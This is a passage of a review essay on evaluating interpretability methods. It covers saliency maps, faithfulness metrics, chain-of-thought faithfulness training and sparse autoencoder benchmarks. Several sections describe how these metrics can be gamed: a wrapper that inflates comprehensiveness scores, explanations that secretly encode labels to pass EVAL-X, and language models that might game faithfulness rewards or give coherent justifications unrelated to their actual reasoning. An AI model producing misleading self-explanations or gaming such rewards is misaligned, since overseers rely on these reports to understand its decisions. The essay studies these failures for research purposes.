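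For Integrated Gradients, much of this dependence on encoding comes from the baseline, which is usually zero. Zero is black under the normal encoding, so a pale watermark is far from the baseline and tends to get large scores. Under the reversed encoding zero is white, and the same watermark is close to the baseline. One map therefore describes the difference from a black image, and the other the difference from a white one. This is a serious practical problem for people who use the default baseline without considering the encoding, but it doesn't show that the scores are unrelated to the network.

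### Does salience explain the maps?

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, meaning how strongly a structure stands out in the image, and are largely independent of the model. The experiment supports the claim about salience better than the claim about independence, because a network may respond to a watermark it never learned to use. Sharp lettering can activate the same edge-detecting filters that a convolutional network uses to recognise ears and noses.

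The AUROC figures suggest that this happened. Networks trained without watermarks scored 89.8 on clean images, 87.1 on balanced ones and 84.7 on confounded ones, so the watermark evidently changed their outputs. Since performance was worst when most of the watermarks were on dogs, the watermark probably shifted those outputs towards "cat". On a model-level reading, it is then correct to give the watermark some importance, even though it was irrelevant in training.

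The balanced networks are stronger evidence for Clark and colleagues' argument. The watermark barely affected these networks' performance, but Integrated Gradients gave it about 90 percent of the importance it had in the confounded networks. The balanced networks might have used the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the image, which would justify some importance. Even so, the maps failed to distinguish networks that used the watermark as evidence from networks that did not.

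Taking absolute values may have hidden part of the difference. In a confounded network, the watermark should mostly push the prediction towards "dog", so its pixels' scores should have a consistent sign. In a balanced network, positive and negative scores could largely cancel. Sundararajan and Taly's experiment gives a reason to expect signed scores to do better, at least for Integrated Gradients. Clark and colleagues removed the signs to measure importance regardless of class. Many published maps do the same, so the result applies to those maps but not to signed scores.

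The choice of methods and networks also limits the conclusion. Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε all approximate the gradient multiplied by the input, so their nearly equal results are closer to one finding than to three. The study did not include the plain gradient or GradCAM, which passed the randomisation tests, or methods such as LIME that hide parts of the image. All the networks were small, with three convolutional layers, a standard design that Clark and colleagues chose for comparison with earlier studies. They left other architectures to future work. Larger networks might ignore an irrelevant watermark more completely, but the experiment can't show whether their maps would reflect this.

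Haufe and colleagues argue that many methods define importance only by their own algorithm, which leaves no independent standard for calling a map wrong. The watermark study used such a standard, whether a map separates informative from uninformative features. Another is how much a network's output changes when the watermark is added. Clark and colleagues had matching images with and without the watermark, so they could have reported this change for each network and compared it with the importance scores.

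### Finding a shortcut and confirming it

Attribution has helped to find real shortcuts. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used LRP to compare two accurate image classifiers, a neural network and an older model based on Fisher vectors. For some horse photos, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photos in this widely used dataset of nearly 10,000 images had such a tag, and nobody had noticed.

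When the researchers then cut the tag out of the photos, the Fisher vector model's prediction of "horse" weakened greatly, but the neural network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits establish that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag, which the map alone could not establish.

Salience doesn't easily explain why two maps of the same photo differ so much, although the models were of very different kinds. It also doesn't explain well another of the paper's findings, that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the mostly plain blue padding at the edges of the image. The researchers found this by grouping similar maps, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

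DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, added a control to this kind of check. Their saliency maps often highlighted the letters that mark left and right on a chest X-ray. The style of these letters differed between the sources of positive and negative images. The researchers swapped the markers between X-rays and measured the change in the predicted odds of COVID-19. Since any pasted patch might disturb a network, they also swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers changed the odds significantly more than swapping random patches did.

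The same check would probably have distinguished the networks in the watermark study. Adding the watermark should raise the predicted probability of "dog" in a confounded network, change it little in a balanced one, and perhaps lower it in a network that had never seen a watermark. The edit takes seconds, but the engineer has to know which feature to test. An engineer who doesn't know still depends on the map to find one, and a map that tends to highlight conspicuous structures could miss a faint shortcut.

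## Metrics that grade explanations, and what happens when they are optimised

Swapping the markers on an X-ray tests one suspected feature at a time. To compare explanation methods on thousands of ordinary inputs, researchers need an automatic test, and nobody knows which features the model used for those inputs. Researchers usually get around this by removing features. If an explanation gives a word a high importance score, deleting that word should change the prediction. Scores based on this idea are called faithfulness metrics because they are meant to measure how well an explanation reflects the model's computation.

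### Grading by removal

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a short film review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model is 70 percent confident that the review is positive. Suppose an explanation highlights the words "like" and "great". Two common metrics compare the model's confidence on the whole review $x$ with its confidence on the highlighted words $e$ and on the remaining words $x\setminus e$:

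$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus e),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(e)-f(x)$$

Here $f$ is always the confidence in the model's original answer. If it is 0.4 without the highlighted words and 0.65 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.3 and sufficiency is −0.05. Higher is better for both. (Many papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.)

A deletion test removes features step by step, starting with the most important, and records the model's confidence after each step. Suppose the tester deletes the eight words of the review two at a time, beginning with "like" and "great". The confidence starts at 0.7 and is 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 after the four deletions, so the average of the five values is 0.5. If another explanation ranks those two words last, the confidence might start at 0.7 and then be 0.7, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.5, with an average of 0.65. The first explanation scores better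 because its average is lower. Some researchers instead report the average drop from the original confidence, here 0.2 and 0.05, and call that comprehensiveness too. Other versions count how many words must be deleted before the model changes its answer.

All these tests run the model on text that no reviewer would write. The model's confidence may fall because the missing words mattered, or simply because the text is broken. Permutation importance has the same extrapolation problem, but here it affects the test that is supposed to tell good scores from bad ones. With images, the tester must also decide what replaces the removed pixels. Black is a poor choice for a handwritten digit on a black background, since replacing a background pixel would change nothing.

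Remove-and-retrain, which Sara Hooker and others proposed in 2019, avoids the unfamiliar inputs. The tester deletes the highest-scoring features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls. However, Hsia and colleagues point out that the explanation was about the original model, not the new one. Like LOCO, the test can also miss a feature's importance when another feature carries the same information. When the bank records income twice, an explanation that correctly names the form column gets a bad grade, because the retrained model can use the payslip.

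Another option is to train the original model on inputs with gaps, so that it is used to them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. The model learns by restoring masked words, and so learns to represent the absence of information at a position. A drop in its confidence after masking is easier to interpret than the same drop in a model that has never seen a mask. But masked inputs are still easy to recognise, and a developer could make a model treat them differently from other inputs.

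### A wrapper that raises the score

Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that does this to existing models. It contains a second network, the case detector, which is trained to recognise whether an input is a whole review, only the review's highlighted words, or the review without those words. It also learns which label the highlighted words belong to, so with two labels it must distinguish five cases.

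If the detector classifies the input as a whole review, the wrapper returns the original model's answer. If it classifies the input as the highlighted words for "positive", the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 in "positive". If it classifies the input as a review with those words removed, the wrapper returns a confidence of 0 in "positive". In the example above, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and sufficiency from −0.05 to 0.3. Their sum is then 1, the maximum, because the sum equals $f(e)-f(x\setminus e)$ and both terms lie between 0 and 1.

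The experiments used film reviews and several other text datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations. Each explanation was the top-scoring tenth of the words. One method, a control, highlighted words at random. On the film reviews, the wrapped and unwrapped models made the same predictions, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 92.4 out of 100.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, wrapped model | Sum with sufficiency, original | Sum with sufficiency, wrapped |
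| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Explanations made of random words score 0.65 on the wrapped model, while LIME scores 0.38 on the original. Anyone who trusted the metric would therefore prefer an explanation chosen without looking at the model. The paper reports the same figures for random words on film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, so one row may be a copying error. The conclusion holds either way, because on MultiRC, another reading task, random words on the wrapped model score 0.75 and unmodified LIME scores 0.31.

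Comprehensiveness rose more than sufficiency because it had more room to rise. The original model was still 77.7 percent confident on average without the highlighted words of a film review, and the wrapper cut this to 1.6 percent. With only those words, the original model was already 85.8 percent confident.

Hsia and colleagues say that the wrapped model typically gives the same explanations as the original for whole reviews. This is clearest for attention and Integrated Gradients, which they compute from the review itself. LIME runs the model on reviews with missing words, so if LIME were recomputed on the wrapped model, the detector might react to some of those reviews and change the scores.

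The wrapped model is no improvement for a user who reads real reviews. The metrics describe it correctly, since its confidence does collapse when the highlighted words are removed, but such inputs never occur. Similarly, the three loan models agreed on every real borrower and differed only when the form and payslip disagreed.

Hsia and colleagues argue that serious efforts to raise a benchmark score should produce real progress. They cite ImageNet, where lowering the error rate required real advances in computer vision. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency fail this demanding standard. The experiment is weaker evidence against using these metrics privately, on a fixed model that nobody has adjusted to score well. The unfamiliar inputs still cause errors in that case, but only by accident.

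The wrapper manipulates the grade without changing the explanation, but researchers have also built models whose LIME and SHAP scores hide a feature the models rely on.

### Explanations that encode the answer

The second target of Hsia and colleagues was EVAL-X, a pair of metrics for systems that classify a text from a selection of its words, like the rationale models in the beer-review experiment. Such a system can use the selection as a code. For example, it might select a full stop when it predicts that a review is positive and a comma when it predicts that it is negative. The classifier can then get every answer from the punctuation, even though the punctuation doesn't explain why a review is positive or negative.

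EVAL-X is meant to catch this with an independent evaluator, a network trained to predict the true label from randomly masked texts. The evaluator receives only the selected words. A full stop gives it no information about the label, so its accuracy should fall well below the system's. Hsia and colleagues counted a fall of more than 10 percent as detection.

They then designed two codes that escape detection. The first selects the words in the review that are most typical of the model's predicted label in the training data, without checking which words the model used. With ten words per review, the evaluator reached 83.7 percent accuracy, just close enough to the model's 92.5 percent to pass. With a hundred words, the gap almost disappeared.

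The second code queries the evaluator and selects any single word that makes it give the desired label. This works perfectly with access to the evaluator. For cases without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four imitations of the evaluator and chose words by a vote among them. Such imitations are easy to train because the training data and procedure are known. The resulting explanations passed on both metrics when they were at least 50 words long.

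The first code is less absurd than the punctuation one, because a word like "superb" is evidence that a review is positive. On a data-level reading, the selected words might therefore fairly justify the label. They are useless on a model-level reading, because a model that reached the same answers for entirely different reasons would have received the same explanations.

### Optimising the explanation in the open

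Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, draw almost the opposite conclusion from the fact that these metrics are easy to optimise. They suggest that researchers who believe comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation could search directly for the explanation with the best score, instead of designing a method like LIME on other principles and testing it afterwards.

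For some metrics, the explanation that scores best is known in advance. Occlusion scores each word by how much the prediction changes when that word alone is removed, so it is bound to do best on a test of whether removing higher-scored words one at a time changes the prediction more. More generally, every explanation method comes first on some metric, such as closeness to its own output. Coming first therefore means little unless there is an independent reason to care about the metric.

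Zhou and Shah kept the model fixed and searched for the ranking of words that maximised the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, each averaged over all steps of removal or insertion. Trying every ranking is impossible, because a typical sentence in their data had 19 words, which can be ordered in about $10^{17}$ ways. They used beam search, which builds the ranking from the most important word down and keeps only the 100 best partial rankings at each step. This took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Keeping only the best one at each step took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on this sum.

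The researchers were aware of Goodhart's law, so they also checked the result on tests they had not optimised for. Four of these tests were other removal metrics. They also retrained the model on sentences with random labels and a planted clue, so that the model had to use the clue. The last two columns of the table show what share of the planted words each method ranked at the top when the clue was a whole sentence, such as "Not worth the money!" The first of these columns covers the case where both classes had planted sentences, and the second covers the case where only the positive class did.

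| Method | Target metric | Top word's removal flips the answer | Words removed before the answer flips | Clue found, both classes | Clue found, one class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
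| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The explanations found by search did about as well on most of these tests as those from the best existing methods. Zhou and Shah also looked for signs that the search had exploited quirks of the model, for instance by finding a word that matters only in one odd fragment of the sentence. If it had, slightly shuffling the ranking should ruin the score. The scores of the searched explanations fell only a little faster than those of the others and stayed higher even after considerable shuffling.

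One metric checks whether the model's confidence rises steadily as words are added back. The random explanation scored highest on it, at 0.599, compared with 0.423 for beam search and 0.342 for LIME. Zhou and Shah concluded that the metric is fundamentally flawed, which they might have missed without a random control.

I read the results as less favourable to optimisation than Zhou and Shah do. The other removal metrics share the target metric's weakness, since they also depend on broken sentences. The planted clues are the independent check, and there the optimised explanations, which had a clear lead on the target, beat LIME in one column and lost to it in the other. The plain gradient is stronger evidence still, because it did far worse than the other real methods on the target but found planted sentences about as well as they did. The metric evidently does distinguish real methods from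 random explanations, but it is a poor guide to how the real methods rank.

The two papers' results are compatible because Hsia and colleagues changed the model while keeping the explanation fixed, whereas Zhou and Shah searched for explanations of a fixed model. Searching for explanations allows much less freedom than changing the model, because a ranking of 19 words cannot change what the model does. Zhou and Shah tested one model on one dataset of film-review sentences. Before anyone deploys explanations found this way, they advise studying whether the explanations can be manipulated.

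Their planted clues also suggest a test that is harder to game. An explanation method can't optimise agreement with a clue that the tester keeps secret, just as a classifier can't optimise accuracy on labels it never sees. Removal metrics lack this protection because anyone can compute them from the model, the input and the explanation.

### Metrics that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares metrics for local explanations of tabular classifiers and finds that they disagree on which explanations are most faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the same disagreement among comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, and calls it a practical problem for developers and auditors. Infidelity compares the change in output that the scores predict for an altered input with the actual change.

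Some disagreement between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is unavoidable, however well they are measured. Sufficiency measures whether the highlighted words are enough on their own, while comprehensiveness measures whether the model can do without them. Zhou and Shah mention the review "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Suppose a model is 90 percent confident if at least one of the three adjectives is present and 50 percent confident otherwise. An explanation that highlights only "great" has perfect sufficiency, since that word alone keeps the confidence at 90 percent. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the other two adjectives keep the confidence at 90 percent when "great" is removed.

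Even with a single metric, researchers must choose how to apply it, and they can make choices that favour a particular method. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström ran deletion tests on images with three sizes of deleted region and three replacements for the deleted pixels (two kinds of noise and blurring), both with and without normalising the scores. All 18 combinations are defensible, and similar ones appear in published papers.

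On handwritten digits, the gradient scored best when pixels were replaced with noise (20.23, where lower is better, against 23.94 for SHAP and 25.19 for LRP). When they were replaced with blur, LRP scored best (19.31, against 22.96 for the gradient and 24.87 for SHAP). On a set of chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues found settings under which each of the three methods won, though SHAP won only narrowly (19.55 against 19.95). On ImageNet photos, the gradient came first even under the settings they picked to favour each of its rivals, but its lead was very small under those picked for SHAP (74.21 against 74.66).

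They suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. Under the settings taken from the literature, the gradient ranked first on three of the four datasets, but its average rank across all settings and datasets was the worst of the three methods. The ranks varied so much between settings that the small difference between LRP and SHAP means little. Averaging makes it harder to pick a flattering setting, but it requires many more runs, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

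### Human ratings as a check on automatic scores

Metrics that compare an explanation with a human-written answer avoid broken inputs. Schuff and colleagues studied such metrics on the HotpotQA leaderboard, where systems answer questions and list the sentences that support their answers. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which measures how much their answers and supporting sentences overlap with those chosen by human annotators.

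The researchers took ten systems from the leaderboard and added five artificial ones, such as one with correct answers and random supporting sentences. They recruited 75 people, assigned five to each system, and had each person rate 25 answers and explanations. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the ratings were below 0.5. A factor analysis, which groups measurements that vary together, placed the automatic scores for answers with people's judgements of whether the answers were correct, but did not place joint-F1 with any human ratings.

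Schuff and colleagues then computed the correlations for systems submitted within the same twelve months and moved this window forward in time. The correlation between joint-F1 and the ratings fell from moderately positive to low, and in some cases negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, since later teams built their systems to score well on the leaderboard. That is plausible, but the ten systems were spread over several years, so each window contains only a few. Later systems may also have been more similar in quality, which would lower the correlation even if the score still measured quality as well as before.

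The study provides only indirect evidence about removal metrics. Joint-F1 measures overlap with what annotators considered relevant, and the participants judged whether explanations seemed helpful and consistent. Neither the annotators nor the participants could see what the system had computed, so the ratings cannot show whether an explanation was faithful.

### Training language models on faithfulness metrics

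Large language models can explain their answers in words, and many write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Like an importance score, such an explanation presents certain facts as the reasons for the output. Researchers grade it in similar ways, by changing the input or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Developers can train the model that writes the explanation, so they can optimise these metrics far more directly than LIME's designers could.

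Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models on one metric and measured how the others changed. Four of their six metrics alter the model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with meaningless symbols, or paraphrasing it. The first three count the reasoning as faithful if the model's confidence in its answer drops, and the fourth does so if the confidence stays the same. A fifth metric uses Shapley values to compare which input words drove the answer and which drove the explanation. The sixth erases the knowledge in a reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes.

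For each question, the researchers sampled several chains of thought and scored them on the chosen metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the best one or to prefer the best to the worst. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

Training on one of the four reasoning metrics raised another in 45 of 72 cases on the first set of questions and 51 of 72 on the second. About half would have risen if the training had no systematic effect on the other metrics, so improvements did transfer, but unreliably. Training on the inserted-mistake metric worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that training a model to react to changes in its reasoning can make it worse at ignoring changes that don't matter.

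Training on the weight-erasing metric raised the other metrics more consistently, in 24 of 30 cases on the first set of questions and 23 of 25 on the second. The researchers therefore recommend this metric as the safer training target.

They also combined models trained on different metrics by adding up the changes to their weights. One combination raised the score for cutting the reasoning short from 0.12 to 0.38 and the score for meaningless symbols from 0.15 to 0.38. Judged by those two scores alone, it would look like a great success, but the paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04.

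A rise in several metrics at once does not prove that explanations have become more faithful. In one of the paper's examples, the model originally chose "a spa trip" as the best way to improve health, but its explanation was that a spa trip might not improve health. After training, it chose the same answer, and its explanation was that a spa trip provides rest, which is good for health. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the shared gains to this better fit between reasoning and answer. The new text is more coherent, but a model could produce a coherent justification for an answer it had reached in some other way. The researchers call the metrics proxies and do not claim to have validated them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that reprints the study, Sun (2026) concludes that no single metric is sufficient for all tasks.

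### Watching for reward gaming

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used reinforcement learning, which has a model try out many explanations and makes the rewarded ones more likely. They inserted either a random word or a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", into a question. Let $I$ be 1 if the insertion changed the model's answer and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the explanation mentioned the insertion and 0 otherwise. The model got a reward whenever $I$ and $M$ were equal. The final grade is the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over the whole dataset.

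The researchers balanced the data so that half the insertions had changed the answer. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, therefore gets the reward half the time and a correlation of zero. On hints, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.664 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.607 for Qwen3 8B. On random words it reached 0.536 and 0.404. (The paper gives the same 0.664 and 0.607 for a different experiment, in which the models only had to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. One of the pairs may be a copying error.)

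Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model might copy large parts of the question into its explanation to make sure it mentions the insertion. They found no significant increase in the overlap between question and explanation where copying would have increased the reward. A model might also write very short explanations to avoid mentioning anything by accident. Explanations did become shorter, especially when the model did not mention the insertion. The researchers acknowledge that the shorter explanations may leave out context that a human overseer needs.

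Another shortcut would pass both checks. The model sees its own answer before it writes the explanation, so it could mention the teacher whenever the answer agrees with the teacher's. Suppose every changed answer moved to the one in the hint, and half of the unchanged answers already agreed with it. This rule would then produce a correlation of

$$\frac{0.5\times0.25-0\times0.25}{\sqrt{0.5\times0.5\times0.75\times0.25}}\approx0.58$$

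without any knowledge of what had influenced the model. An outsider could apply the same rule. The paper's results don't show that the models learned it, but they would fit. The improvement carried over to new datasets with the same kind of insertion, and hardly at all from one kind of insertion to the other. The only clear exception was Llama, which reached 0.178 on hints after training on random words.

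The labels can also become outdated during training, because the researchers determined only once, beforehand, which insertions changed the model's answers. The reward may then be based on decisions that the model would no longer make. Cheah and colleagues concede that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

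Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, grade an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. They show a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, and ask it to guess the first model's answer to a similar question. The predictor guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If $A$ is the share of correct guesses, the grade is

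$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

which stands for normalised simulatability gain. If the explanation raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, it removes 6 of the 20 points of error and NSG is 30 percent. A negative value means that the explanation misled the predictor.

The similar questions come from real datasets about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. Each differs from the original in at most two features. For example, a patient might be older or have a different kind of chest pain. The test therefore avoids the damaged inputs that removal metrics create. A rejected loan applicant would also want to know something similar to what it measures.

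Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five predictor models. Every model's explanations helped on average, with an NSG between 11 and 37 percent. By subject, the NSG ranged from 6 percent on moral dilemmas to 43 percent on diabetes. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would have reached 78 percent, while its explanations achieved 36 percent.

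Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

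A plausible explanation might help the predictor even if it had nothing to do with the model's own reasoning. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small even for the GPT-5 family, where it was largest. The models' own explanations achieved 35.9 percent there and the replacements 31.7, so models without access to the original model's inner workings provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit.

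The source of the benefit matters a great deal to someone looking for hidden reasons behind a model's decisions, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict them. An average gain is also little reassurance to someone looking for hidden reasons if the rare misleading explanations are the dangerous ones. Mayne and colleagues note that their models had no evident incentive to misreport their reasoning, and that the score provides no worst-case guarantees.

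Mayne and colleagues also suggest using NSG as a training incentive. A model could then raise its score by listing its likely answers to neighbouring cases, which would help the predictor without giving any reasons. It could also start deciding cases by cruder rules that are easier to state, which would make its explanations more accurate but its decisions worse. They measured only models that had not been trained on NSG, so their results cannot show how well the metric would work after such training.

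## Scores for features found inside language models

To look for hidden reasons behind a language model's answers, researchers can examine its internal activity instead of relying on its explanations. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, so knowing that it matters to an answer explains little. Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find more meaningful units in these vectors.

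### How a sparse autoencoder learns

The method rests on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than its vectors have entries. Each feature $f_j$ is a direction, and an activation vector $x$ is a sum of a few of them:

$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j$$

For any one token, most of the $a_j$ are zero. An SAE tries to recover the features from the activation vectors alone. Its encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list of non-negative numbers $z_j$, called latents. Its decoder has one direction $d_j$ for each latent and adds up these directions, each multiplied by $z_j$, to make a reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises

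$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most latents to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Many newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active at once.

The true features $f_j$ do not appear in this formula because nobody knows what they are, so even a perfect score would not guarantee that the decoder's directions match them. Suppose two features often occur together and have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. When both have strength 1, using one latent for each adds 2 to the penalty sum. A single latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector and adds only $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The penalty therefore favors giving the combination its own latent, even if the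 model treats the two features separately.

### Four proxies

Researchers cannot compare the latents with the true features, so they use other measures of quality. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines four of these measures.

Explained variance measures how well the SAE reconstructs activation vectors. It is 1 if every reconstruction is exact and 0 if the SAE does no better than predicting the average vector.

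The automated interpretability score measures whether the latents have simple descriptions. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a description, such as "words expressing kindness". A second model uses only the description to guess which of 100 new passages activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing at random gives a score of 0.5.

Sparse probing tests whether a known concept, such as a text's language, corresponds to a small number of latents. The tester finds the latent whose activity differs most between texts with and without the concept, then trains a classifier on that latent alone. A classifier that guesses at random scores 0.5.

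Causal editing tests the effect of changing the latents. For example, the tester replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with the kind of weight-randomisation check that others had used on saliency maps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. As a control, they also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so a word such as "bank" had no consistent representation.

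For the largest model, the interpretability scores from trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for trained and random networks too.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because it preserves patterns in the text. If $x$ is a sum of a few features, multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

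$$Wx=\sum_j a_j\,(Wf_j)$$

which is a sum of equally few features with the same strengths and new directions. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers with the usual non-linear step also preserved this structure or even strengthened it. An SAE can therefore find a latent that is active whenever "bank" occurs, and the description "the word bank" will be correct. The high score is not a mistake, but it doesn't show that the network learned anything.

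Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks with another measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random networks. They also cite earlier work that used SAEs and found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. This fits their explanation, since a concept like a knight fork does not correspond to a single token.

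### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, the directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. The frozen-encoder version does the reverse, so chance determines which inputs activate a latent, apart from a threshold that the SAE can learn. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

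The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active per token.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract compares the best baseline for each metric with the fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The frozen decoder that nearly ties on probing does much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder that ties on editing is further behind on probing. Across several models and layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so "come close" is a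 fairer description of the baselines than "match". The gap is still strikingly small. On probing, for example, the frozen decoder achieved 87 percent of the trained SAE's improvement over chance.

The baselines are also only partly random. Both frozen-decoder versions have a fully trained encoder, which determines when a latent is active, and probing and interpretability scores depend only on that. When Chanin (2026) shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the SAE's probing and interpretability scores did not change, while its causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. It is therefore unsurprising that an SAE with a random decoder nearly matches a fully trained one on probing. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder is a harder test of these two metrics, and only about 30 percent of its latents had interpretability scores above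 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that start, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these decoders have almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given feature, but a partial match may be enough for editing. Their stricter tests partly address this objection. When they required a similarity of at least 0.95 to the start, a latent could reach only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to it, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

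Chanin also tested an SAE with entirely random weights, adjusted to have the usual number of active latents. It scored 0.69 on interpretability, against 0.79 for the trained SAE, 0.74 against 0.86 on probing with five latents, and 0.29 against 0.70 on causal editing. The metrics can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from an entirely random one, but without the trained SAE's score for comparison, a reader could easily mistake a probing score of 0.74 for a modest success.

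### Is the metric at fault, or the autoencoder?

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Heap and colleagues similarly say that their findings do not imply that SAEs fail to learn real features. This reasoning is sound, because if an SAE can score well without learning real features, a high score doesn't show whether it has learned them. But high scores on these metrics were a large part of the case for SAEs, so the findings do weaken that case.

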